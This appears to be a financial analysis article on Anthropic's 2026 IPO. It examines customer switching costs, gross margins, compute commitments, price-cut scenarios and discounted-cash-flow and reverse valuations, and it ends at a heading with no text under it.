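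Switching costs also partly protect a supplier that has fallen behind. If the rival's agent is worth 15% more to the firm, or $3 million over two years, the firm will switch at equal prices even though moving costs $1 million. But the supplier can keep the firm by charging 10% less than the rival, instead of the 15% less it would need if moving were free.

As a customer's bill grows, the cost of moving does less to keep it from leaving, unless that cost grows too. Anthropic's existing customers spend about nine times as much as they did a year earlier. If the firm's bill grew that much and moving still cost $1 million, the two-year limit would drop from 5% to about 0.6%.

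Published estimates of switching costs are rare, but PitchBook made one for Anthropic, which rents computing from SpaceX. It estimated that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. Anthropic would pay about $37.5 billion over the rest of the contract, so SpaceX could charge 8% to 13% more than an equal supplier before Anthropic would save money by leaving.

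### What a move involves

The table shows the estimated cost of switching coding tools for a hypothetical firm with 2,000 programmers. Each programmer uses $5,000 worth of a coding agent a year, and staff time costs $90 an hour.

| What the firm has to do | Invented cost | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Change the model behind an interface | $5,000 | Routing services |
| Rewrite prompts and tests | $150,000 | Coding agents |
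| Retrain programmers, three hours each | $540,000 | Tools that work with several models |
| Approve the new supplier's security | $55,000 | Buying through an approved cloud company |
| Reconnect internal systems | $150,000 | Common standards, coding agents |
| Move or rebuild stored context | $50,000 | Storing it outside the supplier's service |
| **Total without a contract minimum** | **$950,000** | |
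| Pay the rest of a contract minimum | $4 million | Using it up before leaving |

Without the contract, the firm's supplier can charge a premium of just under 5% over two years. With it, the limit is almost 25%.

Changing the model is the cheapest step in leaving. OpenRouter's customers do it by changing one setting, and *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) describes how companies are adding similar routing software to their own systems. The paper predicts that lock-in will persist where a company has built a product around one model's particular features or has fine-tuned a model (trained it further on the company's own data).

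Prompts take more work to move, because instructions that suit one model may work poorly with another. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists prompt libraries and internal tests tuned to a particular model among the costs of leaving. It also includes the work of giving an agent permissions and building it into continuous integration, which automatically checks each code change before it joins the main program.

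Some of what a team learns about using one model carries over to the same developer's next model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) calls this effect learning-based lock-in. A team that has learned how to get good results from Claude will probably find the next Claude easier to adopt than a GPT model of the same quality. Each new release then gives the current developer a small advantage, even though the team has to change models either way.

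Standards reduce the cost of reconnecting systems. The most important is Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), which gives models a common way to reach outside tools and data. A firm that has built an MCP connection to its bug tracker can reuse it with another supplier's agent. But according to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), applications still handle logins and the choice of model differently, so switching still costs something even when both suppliers support the standard.

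The same study argues that lock-in may grow as tokens get cheaper, because developers will earn more from what surrounds the model. Agents increasingly remember past work, and some suppliers also store a customer's documents in searchable form. Both the memories and the stored documents can be difficult to export. Cached text also stays with the old developer, but replacing it costs little. Sending a 200,000-token session to GPT-6.2 Astra costs $1.60 at the full input price.

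Coding agents can do much of the rewriting needed to switch, so the product makes its supplier easier to replace. If agents halved the cost of rewriting prompts, tests and connections, the total switching cost would fall by $150,000, and the limit on the premium would fall from 4.75% to 4%. Agents help less with retraining and security approval, which depend on people and make up most of the cost in this example.

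### Contract minimums

A contract can bind a customer more firmly than most of these costs, but Herrera and Kahn found that many of Anthropic's customers can leave with little or no notice. Before the filing, PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes told Morningstar that Anthropic's revenue was "repeatable but not necessarily contractual."

Anthropic's discounts for customers who accept multi-year minimums fit the theory, with the discount as the investment and the later years of the contract as the harvest. But customers have good reason to be careful, because the price of a given quality of output has been falling by about 70% a year. A customer who promised to buy one model's tokens at a fixed price would soon be paying far more than the market price for the same quality.

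A minimum spend set in dollars, as Anthropic's are, is safer for the customer if the money can go toward the newest Claude model, because the customer isn't stuck with an old one. The customer still risks being tied to Anthropic when a rival pulls ahead. For a firm that spends $10 million a year, a 10% discount is worth $1 million a year, so signing is a bad deal if the firm expects the freedom to leave to be worth more than that.

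The $4 million in the table also overstates how well a minimum commitment protects a supplier. The firm can send new work to a rival while it uses up the commitment on existing work, so the supplier gets its $4 million but may already have lost the growth in the firm's spending.

### Customers who already use a rival

Many customers have already paid part of the cost of leaving because they use several competing suppliers at once, which is called multi-homing. Nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's customers on Ramp also pay OpenAI. If the invented firm had already approved and connected a rival's agent, and its programmers already knew how to use it, leaving would cost only about $200,000 instead of $950,000. The current supplier could then charge a premium of just 1%.

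Demirer and colleagues measured multi-homing with records of how much each business customer of Microsoft's Azure cloud service used each model. Between mid-2023 and mid-2025, the share of firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to 50%. For most of these firms, a single model still accounted for over 90% of use, and Demirer and colleagues concluded that the firms were mainly experimenting with the others.

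These figures are weaker evidence about competition between developers than they seem. Azure mostly offered OpenAI's closed models at the time, so a firm that used two of them counted as multi-homing, while a firm that used GPT through Azure and Claude through Amazon counted as having one model. A small second account can also be useful because it lets a firm move quickly if its main supplier raises prices.

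*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found even less multi-homing on OpenRouter, where only 35.8% of applications used two or more models in a month. Multi-homing is far more common across whole companies, which may run dozens of applications that often do one job each. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites figures showing that the share of enterprises using at least three model families rose from 68% to 81% in about a year, while only 11% of teams changed provider.

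The 11% figure is some of the best evidence that business customers stay with their supplier. But a team that keeps its old supplier and gives most of its new work to another may not count as having switched. Together, the two figures suggest that companies more often add a supplier than replace one, which helps a developer keep its customers more than it helps it keep its revenue.

Some large companies have spent heavily so that they can switch between AI developers. JPMorgan built an internal portal for more than 200,000 employees that can use models from different developers. Its chief data and analytics officer said the plan was "not to be beholden to any one model provider," according to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*. Goldman Sachs built its assistant to work with models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Banks have unusually strict rules about depending on one supplier, so other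 industries may not go as far.

Consumers also use several chat assistants. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 237 people and found that 82.4% had used two or more in the previous six months. About 31% of the Claude users who answered had switched to it from another main assistant, compared with 9% of ChatGPT users. The sample was small and unusually interested in technology, but the results suggest that OpenAI leads in consumer subscriptions more because it was first than because its customers find it hard to leave.

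### What happened when rivals released new models

Demirer and colleagues examined whether customers leave for a better model by comparing daily use on OpenRouter in the 20 days before and after several 2025 model releases. They tracked each new model alongside the five most popular models at the time. The method assumes that nothing else affected use in those weeks, and it can miss slower switching.

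When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. Use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash fell very little. Most of Claude 4 Sonnet's early use also came from the previous Claude model. In both cases customers changed models quickly, but mostly from one Anthropic model to another.

Claude didn't lose many tokens to rivals' new models in the short run either. Use of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok Code Fast 1 grew fast without an immediate drop in the use of other popular models. While Grok Code Fast 1 gained its large share, use of Claude 4 Sonnet, then one of the best coding models, kept growing at its earlier pace.

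Over the year, however, the leading developer changed several times. Anthropic reached 50% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025, Google later passed 40%, and xAI gained share from both after August. A developer can lose share without losing any existing work. If Claude handles 100 billion of 200 billion tokens and a rival then adds 200 billion tokens of new work, Claude's share falls from 50% to 25% while its use stays the same.

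Switching costs can keep a payment system on the model it already uses, but they have much less effect on which model a customer chooses for its next project. This matters for companies whose valuations depend on growth. Zhang and colleagues found that leading models lost share within the applications that used them, as a larger share of those applications' spending went to newer models. This could happen without any application shutting down or cancelling anything.

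Developers hold their positions much longer than individual models do. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* found that, on average, 35% of the ten models with the most spending on OpenRouter were still in the top ten after twelve weeks, compared with 80% of the top ten developers. Part of the difference arises because far fewer developers than models compete for the ten places.

Customers may be returning to Anthropic more because it keeps releasing good models than because of switching costs. If so, they would stop returning if it no longer released good models. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a single model loses 96% of its value a year, while the capability a developer carries into its next models loses about 40% to 50%.

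In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analyzed 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter and found that some early groups of users stayed with a model far longer than later groups did. They attribute this to a close match between the users' needs and the model's strengths. Such retention is good for the developer, but it differs from lock-in because the users could still switch to a model that met their needs better.

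The OpenRouter studies all cover customers who chose a service that makes switching easy. According to *AI Premium*, OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's monthly token use. Zhang and colleagues expect large companies with tested connections to their own systems to switch more slowly, but the data don't include them.

### How customers respond to lower prices

Even where switching is nearly free, customers don't always choose the cheapest seller. Demirer and colleagues studied open-weight models that several companies sold at different prices on OpenRouter. When one seller's price was 1% lower, its sales were about 1.1% higher. That is a weak response for identical models, but the estimate covers only short-term changes, and OpenRouter's automatic routing caused some of the response.

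The same study found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar test scores, yet accounted for less than 30% of tokens for most of the period. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* argues that customers pay more for reliability and integration, and to avoid switching costs. Switching costs are probably a minor reason on OpenRouter, where moving is easy. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the tests may miss real differences in quality, or that buyers worry about privacy and support.

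Customers switch when the saving is large enough. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model, to save several million dollars. Quartz (2026) reported in July that American companies had sent more than 30% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models every week since February, up from 4.5% in the first half of 2025. Those models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading American ones.

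The effect on revenue is smaller. If Chinese models handled 30% of a company's tokens at a quarter of the usual price, they would account for only about 10% of its spending. Some of that work may also be new, and not valuable enough for the company to have given it to Claude or GPT.

### Whether switching costs outlast a technical lead

PitchBook's June 2026 note makes the strongest claim for lock-in. It argues that a lead on tests fades within months, but the cost of removing Claude Code from a company's testing and compliance systems lasts longer. PitchBook rated the durability of Anthropic's advantage 9 out of 10, while noting that the score assumed customers were staying.

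Rolfes, who wrote that note, sounded less certain in a later interview, Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, where he said Anthropic still had to "create switching costs by becoming embedded in how those customers operate." Both statements can be true if Claude Code is already hard to remove from software teams but Anthropic's products are not yet as hard to remove in banking or healthcare. The statements still fit together oddly, because Rolfes first cited switching costs as a reason for confidence and later described them as something Anthropic had yet to create.

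Analysts at Morningstar, PitchBook's parent company, rely less on lock-in. In October, *Do AI Labs Like Anthropic and OpenAI Have Economic Moats?*, by Kothari, Malik Ahmed Khan and Tucker Hawthorne (2026), found that the companies' lasting advantages were not yet fully formed. The analysts named two sources of advantage, lower costs and a cycle in which more use provides data that improves the product, but did not name switching costs.

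In *Here's How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Building Economic Moats*, the same analysts pointed out a weakness in that cycle. Business contracts often forbid developers from training on customers' data, and developers buy much of their training material from outside companies that sell to all of them. If the best material is available to every developer, more users won't produce a much better model.

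In November, Khan (2026) gave Anthropic a "narrow" rating in *Chasing New Frontiers*, meaning he expects it to earn unusually good returns for about ten years. He based the rating mainly on Anthropic's research skill and lower costs, and described switching costs as emerging. That description fits the evidence better than PitchBook's claim. Most of Anthropic's revenue is not under long-term contract, many customers already pay OpenAI too, and the strongest sign of loyalty in the usage data is that customers move from one good Claude model to the next.

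PitchBook may still be right about large companies, which the usage studies mostly don't cover. Anthropic's revenue grew by almost half in the third quarter of 2026, even though many users disliked its models and OpenAI was gaining customers faster. Some customers may have stayed because leaving was too much trouble. Others may have had more work to do, or preferred Claude despite the complaints. Total revenue doesn't show how many customers were in each group.

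The industry is also too young for a proper test of switching costs. Claude Code had been fully available for only about 18 months by November 2026, and because revenue grew 12-fold in a year, at most about 8% of current spending can be more than a year old. Damodaran adds that customers haven't yet been through a recession, when they would have to decide which AI spending they could do without. Better evidence would come from whether customers who joined in 2025 stayed through the months when Anthropic's models lagged.

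Inertia may keep customers with Anthropic for now because its bills are small compared with their other costs. In *Why Morningstar Thinks Anthropic Is Worth $1.7 Trillion*, Khan calculated that Claude accounted for less than 0.1% of total spending at the Fortune 500 companies that paid Anthropic over $100,000. For a company with costs of $20 billion, that is less than $20 million, and cutting that bill by 5% would save less than $1 million. If Claude's share of spending grows as much as investors hope, more companies will find it worthwhile to negotiate or leave.

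Switching costs can also work against AI developers. Khan's pessimistic case assumes that companies adopt AI slowly because replacing their existing software and habits is expensive and risky. The connections and approvals that might later keep a bank using Claude are the same kind of obstacle Anthropic must overcome to sell to the bank.

If every Anthropic customer resembled the invented firm, a 5% premium would account for about $4 billion of the company's $81 billion run-rate revenue, and a 25% premium for about $16 billion. Nearly all of either amount would be profit, because charging more for a token doesn't raise the cost of serving it. Since so few customers are under long contracts, an investor has better reason to assume the $4 billion.

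## Checking whether margins survive the compute commitments

A price cut would lower Anthropic's profit as directly as a price increase would raise it, because its costs would stay the same. It would still have to pay for computing it ordered long before it knew what customers would pay.

### Serving customers and developing models

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on research and development (R&D), according to Herrera and Kahn. The $9.7 billion is probably the full R&D budget, including researchers' pay. Herrera and Kahn describe it all as computing and infrastructure, but it can't be, because EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a smaller total for all of Anthropic's computing in those six months. If the $2.4 billion was all computing, about $6.5 billion of the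 $8.945 billion went to other uses, mostly developing models.

The table shows where the money went. "Everything else" is what remains after subtraction, and covers items such as sales staff, administration and donations.

| First half of 2026 | Amount | Per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion | $100.00 |
| Serving customers | $2.4 billion | $14.70 |
| Research and development | $9.7 billion | $59.60 |
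| Everything else | $4.9 billion | $30.00 |
| Operating loss | $0.7 billion | $4.30 |

Anthropic's gross margin was therefore about 85%, the figure in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. PitchBook had estimated only 44%. The two figures may differ partly because they count different costs. Cloud companies that resell Claude keep a cut equal to 6% to 10% of Anthropic's revenue, and the $2.4 billion probably excludes it. Counting the cut as a cost of serving customers would lower the margin to between 75% and 79%, still far above PitchBook's estimate.

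The higher margin also makes Anthropic's flat-rate subscriptions look less generous. At an 85% margin, serving a subscriber who uses $1,500 worth of Claude a month costs about $220, not $840, so the $200 Max plan nearly covers it.

A company can keep 85 cents of each dollar after serving its customers and still lose money, as drug companies sometimes do. Pills are cheap to make, but their price also has to cover the research. Anthropic had $13.9 billion left after serving customers, and spent $14.6 billion on R&D and everything else.

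### Whether development is an investment

A drug company can recover its research costs over many years because a patent blocks competitors. Anthropic has much less time, since most of its revenue comes from models less than six months old, and it has to keep paying for new ones. In *Anthropic's IPO*, Lorica (2026) warned that cutting research might raise margins for a while but would give competitors an opening.

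Some investors may still prefer to treat development as an investment and spread its cost over the life of each model. Suppose a developer spends $5 billion on new models in one half-year and $10 billion in the next, and each half-year's spending brings in revenue for a year. If the developer records the cost when it spends the money, the second half-year's cost is $10 billion. If it spreads the cost over two half-years, that figure falls to $7.5 billion (half of $5 billion plus half of $10 billion), and reported profit is $2.5 billion higher. But if spending then stays at $10 billion, both methods give a cost of $10 billion from the third half-year onward, so spreading the cost raises reported profit only while spending is growing.

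A better reason for optimism is that a model costs the same to develop whether a thousand companies use it or a million. If Anthropic's R&D stayed at $9.7 billion per half-year and its revenue tripled, R&D would fall from 60% of revenue to 20%. Whether Anthropic can hold R&D at that level depends largely on what OpenAI and Google spend, because a developer that falls behind loses programmers as customers within weeks. Some of the capability this spending buys does carry over from one model to the next.

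When valuing an AI developer, it is safest to treat most model development as a recurring cost. An investor who applies a multiple to Anthropic's gross profit is assuming the company could stop developing models and keep its customers, and customers' behavior so far suggests it couldn't.

### Why the totals for Anthropic's commitments differ

Anthropic's accounts show little of what it has agreed to spend in future. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, because cloud companies, landlords and chip lessors own most of the machines and buildings it uses. In return, it has signed compute commitments, contracts to buy or lease computing capacity in future years.

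The largest published total for Anthropic's compute commitments is $900.9 billion, which *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) takes from the version of the prospectus filed on November 10. Most of the lower totals cover fewer contracts or an earlier date. *Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026) relays a count made before the prospectus was public. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) adds up seven contracts from the first version. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) counts only the minimum payments to three companies, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (AIStockWire, 2026) uses a running list of signed deals.

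| Total | Counted by | Date | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | Sean | November 2 | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
| $475 billion | Herrera and Kahn | October 26 | Cloud computing from the main suppliers |
| $517 billion | Parekh | September | Deals known before the prospectus |
| $630 billion | Tully | October 27 | Seven service agreements and equipment leases |
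| $671.5 billion | AIStockWire | November 14 | Signed deals at face value, including "up to" amounts |
| $750 billion | Herrera and Kahn | October 26 | Cloud computing plus chip leases, at most |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo | November 2 | All purchase commitments and leases |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | November 10 | The same, updated |

At the end of June, Anthropic had $265.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchase commitments and $321.4 billion of leases that had not started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). It then signed or amended agreements worth about $245 billion more. The three figures total $832 billion, but the sum is only a rough guide because some of the filing's measures overlap.

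The $900.9 billion may not be the full amount. Anthropic also expects to buy $125 billion to $150 billion of computing on Google's own AI chips between 2028 and 2031, but leaves that estimate out of its table of obligations.

### What Anthropic must pay even if it has no use for the capacity

AIStockWire marks $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. The non-cancelable total includes the $276.2 billion for Google, Amazon and Microsoft. If Anthropic buys less than the minimum from Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. It can leave any of the three contracts if the supplier seriously breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem, and it can cancel parts of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft fails to deliver. Spread evenly over the length of the contracts, these minimums come to about $34 billion a year, or 42% of Anthropic's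 October run-rate revenue.

A contract's face value can greatly overstate how much Anthropic is obliged to pay. Its deal with SpaceX has about $37.5 billion in payments remaining, but leaving at 90 days' notice would cost about $3.75 billion.

Contracts for electricity are much harder to escape. Some of Anthropic's power and data center agreements run for 20 years, with payments that rise annually. Anthropic also has to pay for fuel at some gas-fired power plants, with no upper limit. Its chip leases from Broadcom last only five years, so it could replace a building's chips three times and still be paying for the building's power.

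The payments are also uneven. Anthropic owes $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026. The other $380.9 billion is due over the three and a quarter years from October 2027, or about $117 billion a year. Anthropic's whole computing bill in the third quarter of 2026 was $9.9 billion, an annual rate of about $39 billion. After 2030 the existing contracts average $30 billion a year, though Anthropic will presumably have signed new ones by then.

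### OpenAI's commitments

AIStockWire, using the same method for both companies, counts $730.4 billion of contracts signed by OpenAI, 9% more than Anthropic's total. About $300 billion is with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms, so outsiders cannot tell how much it must pay regardless of use. That amount could be larger than Anthropic's $441.7 billion or much smaller.

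OpenAI's commitments are larger relative to its sales than Anthropic's. OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion at the end of September, according to a Financial Times report cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding It Up* (2026). Its contracts are worth nearly 15 years of sales at that rate. Anthropic's $671.5 billion in commitments is about nine and a half years of its September run-rate revenue, or ten and a half if it excluded the cloud companies' cut from revenue, as OpenAI does for some of its sales.

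A higher figure for OpenAI, $856 billion, covers planned spending rather than signed contracts. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, found it in a July presentation to investors, who had been told $600 billion in February. The presentation also projected that OpenAI would use up $278 billion of cash. The company therefore depends on new investors, and suppliers have provided much of the money so far. Amazon and Nvidia promised $80 billion of the $110 billion investment described in OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026).

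### What a 20% price cut would do

Suppose a developer spends $48 of every $100 of revenue on computing and $41 on everything else, leaving $11 in profit. These numbers are close to Anthropic's. The company spent 48% of its revenue on computing in the second quarter of 2026, and Bloomberg first reported an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter, as Mowshowitz noted.

If the developer cuts its prices by 20% and customers buy the same amount, revenue falls to $80. Costs are still $89, so a profit of $11 becomes a loss of $9. To break even, the developer has to sell 11% more ($89 ÷ $80). To get back to $100 of revenue and $11 of profit, it has to sell 25% more ($100 ÷ $80).

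Those percentages assume that it has enough idle machines to do the extra work. If it doesn't, it has to buy more computing as it sells more:

| Computing that grows with sales | Extra volume to break even | Extra volume to restore the $11 profit |
|---|---|---|
| None, because there is spare capacity | 11% | 25% |
| Only the $15 used to serve customers | 14% | 31% |
| All $48 | 28% | 63% |

The middle row is probably the most realistic for a developer with no spare machines, because training a model costs the same however many people use it. The $15 is Anthropic's serving cost per $100 of revenue in the first half of 2026.

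A developer that becomes more efficient during a price war can keep its gross margin and still lose money. If the developer in this example also cuts the cost of serving each customer by 20%, its serving bill falls from $15 to $12 and its gross margin stays at 85%. But it still loses $6, because it has less money to pay for the same research and staff.

The result also depends on which costs the profit figure includes. Anthropic's official adjusted margin for the third quarter was 15%, or $15 per $100 of revenue. A 20% price cut would turn that into a $5 loss, and sales volume would have to rise 6% to break even. After including shares given as pay and the charitable charges, Anthropic was already losing about $3 per $100 of revenue. The same cut would increase that loss to about $23, and volume would have to rise 29% to break even.

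Customers might well buy that much more. Businesses on Ramp did in October, when the average price of a token fell by a similar amount, but one month is little evidence. Lorica adds that coding may be unusual, because companies that can produce software more cheaply may want more of it. By contrast, an insurer doesn't get more claims when it can process them more cheaply.

### How long the cash would last

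Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including $14.8 billion it could borrow. It then offered the public 801 million new shares, according to its final amendment. At $83 each, these would raise $66.5 billion before fees, and the private sale to suppliers adds $26 billion. The total is about $239 billion, more than three times what Anthropic owes in the first year.

Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, thought that Anthropic could become reliably profitable but that the prospectus didn't settle whether it could grow fast enough to pay for its computing. To estimate roughly how much growth it needs, suppose its revenue stays at October's rate of $81 billion a year until the end of 2030, costs other than computing take 41% of it, and Anthropic neither cancels any contracts nor signs new ones. It would then have about $203 billion to pay for $451.6 billion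 of computing commitments. The shortfall of roughly $250 billion is slightly more than all its available money.

Anthropic could therefore survive nearly four years without any growth, which is longer than one might expect from the $900.9 billion headline figure. It could pay for everything out of sales if revenue averaged $180 billion a year, a little over twice October's rate. But if it had to cut prices by 20% without selling more, the shortfall would grow to about $317 billion, and it would have to find almost $80 billion elsewhere.

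Damodaran puts Anthropic's bond rating at BB+, one step below investment grade. He expects the company to reply that it can now raise money on the stock market. That is true while its share price is high, but the price would probably drop if revenue stopped growing, which is when Anthropic would most need the money.

### Cheaper computing and ways out of the contracts

Anthropic's computing costs have fallen sharply relative to its revenue. For every dollar it spent on computing, it took in about 40 cents of revenue in early 2025, 69 cents at the end of that year and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. That figure fell to $1.72 in the third quarter, when its computing costs grew 77% and its revenue only 47%.

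Anthropic blames short-term rentals, which made up about half of the third-quarter computing bill. With a hypothetical 30% discount on that capacity under long contracts, computing would have taken 49% of revenue instead of 58%. That 49% would have been almost the same as the second-quarter share. According to Nolan, Anthropic expects to replace short-term computing with cheaper capacity in data centers dedicated to its use, the first of which opened in 2026. The saving depends on whether the rest open on time and Anthropic has enough work to fill them. Microsoft has told investors that some of the chips it rents from other companies are arriving late, Sean reported.

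If Anthropic had too much capacity, it might try to sell some, provided its contracts allow that. The price would depend on why it had too much. If customers had moved to OpenAI, OpenAI would need more machines and might pay well for Anthropic's. If businesses everywhere were spending less on AI, most developers would have spare machines and few would want to buy.

Suppliers might also agree to easier terms, because several of them would suffer if Anthropic couldn't pay. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon equal about 19% of the future business Amazon's cloud division has under contract. Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of the $35 billion that another company borrowed to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Amazon and Broadcom also own Anthropic shares or have agreed to buy them. They would probably rather accept smaller payments than none,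 but they could ask for cheap shares or longer contracts in return. The owner of a gas plant has less room to compromise if it borrowed against 20 years of Anthropic's payments.

### The danger of buying too little

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the company must arrange computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will produce. Buying too little sends customers to competitors, and buying too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay. In December 2025 he said the company planned for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, a level it expected to beat about nine times out of ten.

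Anthropic's purchase commitments then grew almost fivefold in six months, but its quarterly revenue grew even faster, so it may still have been cautious. Anthropic says it has underestimated its needs before, and the $5 billion of expensive rentals in the third quarter suggests it did so again.

At current prices, a shortage of compute costs much more than a surplus. Each dollar Anthropic spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026 brought in about $6.80 of revenue. If extra capacity earns the same revenue per dollar when used, it is worth buying whenever the chance of using it is above about 15% ($1 ÷ $6.80). This calculation covers only capacity for serving customers and assumes that prices hold for the length of the contract.

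OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have the same reason as Anthropic to order plenty of computing capacity. If they all do, the industry may have more machines than it needs, and developers will cut prices to fill the idle ones. If prices fell 70% and serving costs stayed the same, a dollar of capacity would bring in only about $2, and Anthropic could justify buying it only if the chance of using it were at least about 50%.

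## Turning the assumptions into a value

Market share, prices, customer loyalty and computing costs together determine how much cash a company can eventually pay its shareholders. Analysts turn assumptions about these into a value in two main ways. In a discounted cash flow, they add up the cash they expect the company to produce, reducing each year's amount for delay and risk. In a reverse valuation, they start from the price and work out what revenue and profit would justify it. In the weeks before Anthropic's IPO, analysts working from much the same facts arrived at values as far apart as $144 billion and $1.48 trillion.

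### The discounted cash flow formula

Money that arrives later is worth less today, because its owner could have invested it in the meantime and because it may never arrive. If an investor requires 10% a year, $100 due in ten years is worth $38.55 now, since $38.55 growing at 10% a year becomes $100. The formula applies the same reduction to every year of a forecast, here ten years long:

value of the business = FCF₁ ÷ (1 + r) + FCF₂ ÷ (1 + r)² + … + FCF₁₀ ÷ (1 + r)¹⁰ + TV ÷ (1 + r)¹⁰

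FCF is free cash flow, the cash left over in a year after the company has paid its costs and taxes and invested in growth:

free cash flow = revenue × operating margin × (1 − tax rate) − reinvestment

Analysts often estimate reinvestment from a ratio of sales to capital. A ratio of 3 to 1 means the company must invest $1 for every $3 of extra yearly sales.

The discount rate, r, is the return investors require for the risk. US government bonds paid about 5% in October 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors, so a young company with volatile sales has to offer much more.

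TV is the terminal value, which covers all the years after the forecast ends:

terminal value = free cash flow in year 11 ÷ (r − g)

Here g is the rate at which cash flow grows from then on. It has to be modest, because a company that outgrew the economy forever would eventually be larger than the economy. Small changes in g have a large effect on the terminal value. If free cash flow is $100 billion in year 11 and r is 10%, the terminal value is $1.43 trillion with 3% growth and $2 trillion with 5%.

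To get from the value of the business to a value per share, the analyst adds the company's cash, subtracts its debts and divides by the fully diluted number of shares.

### What a price of $1.5 trillion requires

A reverse valuation needs fewer inputs. At the IPO price of $83 a share, Anthropic's fully diluted valuation was $1.5 trillion. Suppose that a buyer wants to earn 12% a year for ten years and that investors will then pay 25 times yearly profit for the company.

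$1.5 trillion × 1.12¹⁰ = $4.66 trillion, the value Anthropic must reach

$4.66 trillion ÷ 25 = $186 billion, the yearly profit it then needs

$186 billion ÷ 20% = $930 billion, the yearly revenue it needs at a 20% net margin

At a 10% net margin, it would need revenue of $1.86 trillion. From October's run-rate of $81 billion, revenue would have to grow about 28% a year to reach the lower figure and 37% a year to reach the higher one.

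The profit is about what Nvidia earns now. Dina (2026), in *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*, put after-tax operating profit over the past year at $184 billion for Nvidia and $136 billion for Apple. Anthropic's annual sales of $930 billion would exceed Amazon's, which Lorica noted are above $200 billion a quarter. They would be over a third of the current combined sales of Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Oracle, and $1.86 trillion would be almost three-quarters.

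Comparing a future figure with today's sales makes the target look harder to reach than it is. If inflation averages 2.5%, $930 billion in ten years will be worth about $727 billion in today's money, which is less than Amazon's yearly sales.

The calculation also leaves out dilution from the shares Anthropic will give employees in future years. If the number of shares grows by 2% a year, the company has to be worth 22% more in 2036 for each share to reach its target. On the other hand, the calculation does not include the roughly $220 billion of cash that Anthropic held after the IPO. If Anthropic still had that money in ten years, the revenue it needs would fall to about $890 billion, but it will probably spend much of the cash on computing.

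The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Revenue needed in ten years |
|---|---|
| None | $930 billion |
| Buyer accepts 10% a year | $780 billion |
| Buyer requires 15% a year | $1.21 trillion |
| Number of shares grows 2% a year | $1.14 trillion |
| Investors pay 15 times profit | $1.55 trillion |
| Net margin is 10% | $1.86 trillion |

The multiple of profit explains why published reverse valuations disagree. Damodaran's August 2026 slides, *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, started from a rumored price of $2 trillion for Anthropic. With a 30% after-tax margin and a 10% cost of capital, the company would need revenue of close to $1.2 trillion in ten years, or close to $2 trillion if the market took fifteen years to mature. Chan Ahn, quoted by the brokerage Webull, used the same price and a 10% return but calculated that Anthropic would need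 only $725 billion by 2036. Ahn's lower margin of 25% would by itself raise the required revenue, but he also assumed that investors would pay 25 times free cash flow, while Damodaran's figures imply about 14 times after-tax profit.

A multiple of 14 suits a company whose fast growth is over, while 25 suits one with years of growth ahead. An investor who uses 25 therefore assumes that Anthropic will still be growing strongly after its sales pass Amazon's.

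Many buyers in the IPO used a shorter method. According to a report carried by Euronext, the valuation depended on a forecast that Anthropic would have revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028. On that forecast, $1.5 trillion is about 7.7 times sales. Cape Fear Advisors found that Alphabet was trading at 8.36 times its current sales in October and Meta at 6.66 times. Anthropic's multiple falls between the two, but the comparison holds only if its revenue more than doubles in two years and its margins then resemble theirs.

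The same multiples show how much of the price is for growth that hasn't happened. If investors valued Anthropic's third-quarter sales at Alphabet's or Meta's multiple, 62% to 69% of a $1.5 trillion price would be for future growth. That share was at most 19% at Google's IPO in 2004 and 56% to 65% at Facebook's in 2012.

### Reconstructing Damodaran's $1.48 trillion

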